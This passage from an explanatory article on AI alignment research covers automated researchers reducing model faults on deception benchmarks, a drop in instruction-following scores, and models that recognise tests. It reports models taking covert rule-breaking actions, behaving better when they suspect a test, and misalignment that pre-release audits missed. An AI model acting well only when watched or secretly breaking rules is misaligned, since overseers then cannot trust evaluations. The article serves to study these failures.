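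Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap on the deception benchmarks, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. But the automated researchers had far more attempts. Their figure is the best of roughly 150 methods, and the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Results on the hidden benchmarks and Petri are better evidence because the search did not optimise for them. When the automated researchers had only one visible benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise, which again suggests that varied training targets matter.

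Along with these improvements, the models may have become somewhat worse at following instructions. Scores on IFEval, a test of whether responses meet explicit requirements, fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the check for lost ability because, with only 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The drop is especially concerning for prompt injection, one of the five, because a model can resist planted instructions by becoming less responsive to instructions in general.

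### Models that recognise a test

All these results apply to real use only if a model behaves the same way there as it does in tests. A model that can tell the difference might behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. This is the switching rule from the toy model of a generator marker, where the marker is now anything that makes a situation look staged, such as an implausible company or a conveniently placed secret. Testing with a new generator or task doesn't remove the problem if the new test looks staged too.

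In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI encountered this problem when they trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. Covert actions became much rarer, including in tests unlike the training data. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and in experiments that changed this awareness, they took fewer covert actions when they were aware of a test than when they were not. Apollo and OpenAI therefore couldn't rule out that recognising tests accounted for part of the improvement.

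Chen and colleagues guarded against this in a later experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected any solution that made the model more likely to recognise an evaluation or to refuse harmless requests. The best remaining solution scored 65 per cent on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Rejecting increases keeps the problem from growing, but a model that already recognised many tests could still pass. Claude Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer a held-out test in this experiment.

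Tests can also miss a fault because they never create the conditions for it. Anthropic's assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models reported that pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise deliberately misconfigured so that it cannot be solved within the permitted limits.
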